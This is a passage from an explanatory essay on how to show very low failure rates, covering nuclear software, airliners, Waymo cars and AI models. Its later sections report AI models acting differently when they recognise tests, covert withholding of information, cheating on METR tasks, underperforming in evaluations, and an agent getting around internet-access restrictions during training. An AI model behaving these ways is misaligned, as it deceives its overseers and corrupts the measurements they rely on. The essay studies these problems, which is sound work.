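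The remaining option is to design the system so that it needs less reliable software. Under the British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, nuclear engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Supporting a claim of that size takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. The rest of the plant then has to be safe with software no more reliable than that. Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it, although some readers took the 1993 paper to set such a limit for all software.

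### How airliners became reliable

Airliners should therefore be impossible to certify, yet their record over billions of hours is about as good as the calculations predicted. In his 2023 book *Rational Accidents* and in several papers, Downer explains this by arguing that the calculations are not the real reason for confidence. Regulators do test thoroughly. For example, they fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into an engine at full power, because thawed birds are too dry. But experts still dispute how many birds to use, of which species and at what speed, and nobody can use such tests to establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

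*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that regulators' real evidence for the safety of a new airliner is the record of earlier ones. They look at how the last design performed, satisfy themselves that the changes since then will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well. This works because manufacturers change so little between designs. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers didn't adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

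Long service also exposes failures that nobody would have thought to test for. The industry studies these closely, and investigators have spent years searching the ocean floor for wreckage. They learned from the losses of two Comet airliners in the 1950s that cracks could start at the corners of squarish openings in the cabin, which pressure tests had not revealed. Designers now round the corners. Such lessons are often too specific to help with a very different aircraft, which is another reason to keep the design stable.

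*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by an engineering belief that was well founded but false. In 1988 a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that any tear would open a single flap and let the air out safely. Corrosion and many small cracks prevented the straps from containing the tear. Downer expects such accidents to be more common in very new designs and to recur until engineers correct the false belief. Epistemic accidents also teach engineers more than accidents caused by an unlikely combination of small faults.

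Downer's best example of a break with the tradition is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It flew from 1976 to 2003 and crashed only once, in 2000, but it made only about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made some 232 million over the same period. By the 3/n rule, Concorde's 24 years without a fatal crash showed only that it would crash less than once in about 17,000 flights. Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. That is probably right, though a single crash is weak evidence. An aircraft that crashes on average once in two million flights would have a 2.5 percent chance of crashing in its first 50,000.

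Downer's argument is more convincing as an explanation of how regulators can predict an airliner's safety than as a guide to improving it. His history doesn't show that stability always makes aircraft safer. Jet engines were a large change from piston engines and turned out to be much more reliable. The 737 MAX was a modest revision of a very old design, and two of them crashed. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that step-by-step improvement depends on engineers understanding how the parts affect one another. In some large programs, repairs eventually did as much harm as good.

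### Models that companies replace within months

AI models most obviously lack stability. A company may keep the same general type of network for years, but the parameters change with each new model. Downer observes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that even aviation regulators could never define exactly what counts as a light modification. They can at least compare two sets of drawings, whereas nobody can compare two sets of parameters and see which behaviour has changed. New instructions can also change a model's behaviour, and a few lines of them were enough to make Grok call itself MechaHitler.

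Developers have a great advantage in volume of use. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, three billion messages take about 29 hours. If every serious failure came to light, and none did, the company could claim within two days that fewer than one message in a billion leads to one. Boeing needs decades to collect as many flights. (One in a billion would still be two or three failures a day.)

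But a plane crash is impossible to miss, whereas a person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad, and the company may not either. Some failures also appear only after the model is no longer in use. If a model writes a program with a security hole, attackers may find the hole two years later, when the company has already replaced the model several times.

Developers can also study failures better than air accident investigators can, because they can replay a failure exactly if the arithmetic is repeatable. They can test a new model overnight on every situation in which its predecessors failed, whereas nobody can fly a new airliner through every past accident. Passing these tests proves less than it seems to if the developers also trained the model on those situations, because it may have learned them without learning how to handle similar ones.

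Close study also depends on people reporting what went wrong. Airlines developed this habit over decades, and it was difficult because it meant accepting blame. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These reports can build a shared record of incidents, but that record alone won't show whether a lesson from an older model still applies to a newer one.

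Developers could choose to provide more stability. Software companies already sell versions that they promise not to change for years, except for essential fixes. A hospital might well prefer a model with two years of known failures to a more capable one released last week. The hospital would then go without the improvements, as airlines did when they waited for composites.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars lie between airliners and chatbots. Their software changes often, but they do one job, people notice most of their crashes, and human drivers provide a standard to compare them with. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need

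3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. One death along the way raises this to about 435 million.

Injuries are more common, so researchers can compare them much sooner. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was to blame. For human drivers, they used police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, excluding motorways. They gave more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for an official estimate that about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police.

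Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, but there were so few of these crashes that the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction ran from 39 to 99 percent.

Waymo's own employees did this work, and the result depends on their adjustments. However, unreported crashes would have to be improbably rare to remove a difference this large. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re instead counted claims for which the driver was liable and found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The comparison covers several versions of Waymo's software, so it is evidence more about how the company develops and runs its cars than about any one version. It doesn't show how the cars would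 do in snow or in a city where they have never driven.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to deciding the matter by such averages. A human driver who runs a red light can't defend herself by pointing to 20 careful years, and he thinks a company shouldn't be able to use its computer driver's good average to excuse a mistake that a careful person would have avoided. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, for example if a new technology saves many drunk drivers but endangers a few children who would otherwise have been safe.

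In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, and that some of these incidents happened after the company had changed its software to prevent them. No child was hurt. Waymo recalled the software that December. Nineteen such events would hardly change an injury rate over tens of millions of miles, but once the company knew about the fault, any further delay in repairing it would have exposed children to an avoidable risk.

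Koopman is right about known hazards, but averages still matter. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis has to compare them with the drivers they would replace, and by that comparison a ban would probably lead to more injuries. Once the taxis are running, the company has to remove each hazard it discovers, however good its overall safety record is. The same two standards could apply to a language model that gives medical advice. But nobody has measured how much harm people suffer from following the advice of friends or search engines, so there is no human benchmark to compare the model with.

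### Models that behave differently in tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A steel beam does, because it doesn't respond to being in a laboratory. But a language model responds to everything in its input, and artificial tests often differ from real work in ways the model can detect. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that it is being tested, or acts as if it does.

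If a model handles some real tasks differently from tests, a clean test record has the same gap as a test set that leaves out a group of cases. A million clean tests put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only for tasks the model handles the way it handles tests. If it handles one real task in ten differently and fails on 5 percent of those, it fails on about 5,000 real tasks in a million.

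OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published evidence in September 2025 that this is a practical problem. They trained two of OpenAI's models to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. In one of the models, o3, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

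During the same work, the models' written reasoning began to mention more often that the situation might be a test. The researchers also saw this evaluation awareness rise in a training run meant to improve ability, which had nothing to do with deception. When they edited the reasoning to include the thought that this was a test, the models took fewer covert actions. The models took more when the researchers removed such thoughts. So some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests, and the true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 percent, though nobody knows by how much. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide, since a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

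Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to pass without doing the task. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR published three conflicting time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating, and did not consider them robust.

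A made-up case shows how much the scoring can matter. A model tries a task ten times, and it succeeds honestly in four attempts, fails in three and cheats in three.

| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 4 out of 10, or 40% |
| As a success | 7 out of 10, or 70% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 4 out of 7, or 57% |

The task is beyond the model's time horizon by the first method and within it by the other two. More attempts would make each percentage more precise but would not make the three agree. The tester has to decide what the measurement is for. Cheating should count as failure if the aim is to find out whether the model can be relied on. A tester worried about what the model is capable of may suspect that a model capable enough to cheat could also have done some of those tasks without cheating.

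Some engineered products have behaved differently in tests than in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

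Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception, so investigators could look for the code, read the emails and prosecute the people responsible. Training can produce the same pattern in a language model without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains it. But the West Virginia researchers only had to measure the cars in ordinary use and compare the results with the laboratory's, which didn't require finding a culprit. Europe has since added road tests to its approval process for new cars. AI developers can similarly check a sample of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and compare the failure rate with the one from their tests.

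### Building a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough for a system that has to be very safe, so engineers combine several kinds in a safety case. They start with a claim about a particular system in a particular use and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, a calculation or a record. They also write down their assumptions and look for anything that would defeat the argument.

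Take a company that wants an AI agent to tidy its customer database. The main claim might be that the agent will permanently destroy data in fewer than one task in a million. The company can't test that directly, because it would need three million tasks without a loss. It could instead support two smaller claims:

- The agent wrongly deletes data in fewer than one task in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 realistic tasks without a wrong deletion.
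- The backup fails to restore deleted data less than once in 1,000 attempts. The evidence is 3,000 successful restorations.

If the two failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives one in a million. Each claim has 95 percent confidence, so the two together have at least 90 percent. A good critic would ask whether the agent can delete the backups too. If it can, one mistake could destroy both copies, and the multiplication is no longer valid. The company can prevent this by storing the backups where the agent has no access. The critic would also ask whether the 3,000 tasks resembled real ones, and whether the agent might behave differently outside a test. Because of these doubts, the company could keep the first claim modest and put more effort into the backups, which don't behave differently when tested.

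A safety case can have the right form without having honest content. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

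That assumption misuses service experience. Thirty good years put a limit on how often the average hazard had caused a disaster up to then, but the aircraft were getting older, and the RAF was refuelling them in the air much more than before. Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, objects more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather ask them to show how it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the document a "risk case" and make it short enough for people to read.

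Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates are "so often wrong", and that this is not due to bad intent by the analysts. In their 2011 paper, he and Littlewood say that engineers should state both a claim and their confidence in it. A regulator who reads "fewer than one failure in a million, with 90 percent confidence" knows that there is a one in ten chance that the argument is mistaken.

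Several researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI, and in 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer might use in one. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers which have earned trust judge it to be safe. Evaluation awareness most weakens the argument from trustworthiness, which depends on how the model behaves when nobody is checking. It also weakens the argument that the model is too weak, because a model might perform below its ability in a test. The argument from controls is the most like ordinary engineering, and the company in the example used it when it moved its backups out of the agent's reach.

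In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report, close to a safety case, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. The Nimrod case most needed this kind of outside review. But the report gives no probability, so it is still open to Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that such arguments set no limit on risk.

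In September 2026, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A full safety case would define "confident" by specifying which failures the new safeguards are meant to stop, how often each safeguard may fail, whether one mistake could defeat several at once, and what result would make the company stop again. Outsiders could then check whether the company had met its own standard instead of having to take its word.

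### Testing whether a record carries over

The crux is whether experience with one model is evidence about the next. Developers and outsiders could test this together. A developer would keep a widely used model unchanged for a year or more. Before each later release, it would publish a safety case with numerical predictions, such as how often the new model will give dangerous medical advice or delete files without permission. Outsiders would then count these failures in samples of real use and compare the counts with the predictions and the developer's test results.

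If the predictions held for one release after another, the models would have something like the stability of airliners even though their parameters kept changing, and the record of earlier models would be some reason to trust each new one. If the predictions held for the frozen model but failed for new ones, a model would have to stay in service unchanged to earn trust. If tests regularly showed far fewer failures than real use did, even for the frozen model, developers would have to rely on controls outside the model. None of these results would prove anything about a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks. To guard against one, developers would need to do what the nuclear engineers did and arrange things so that nobody's life depends on a model being that reliable.
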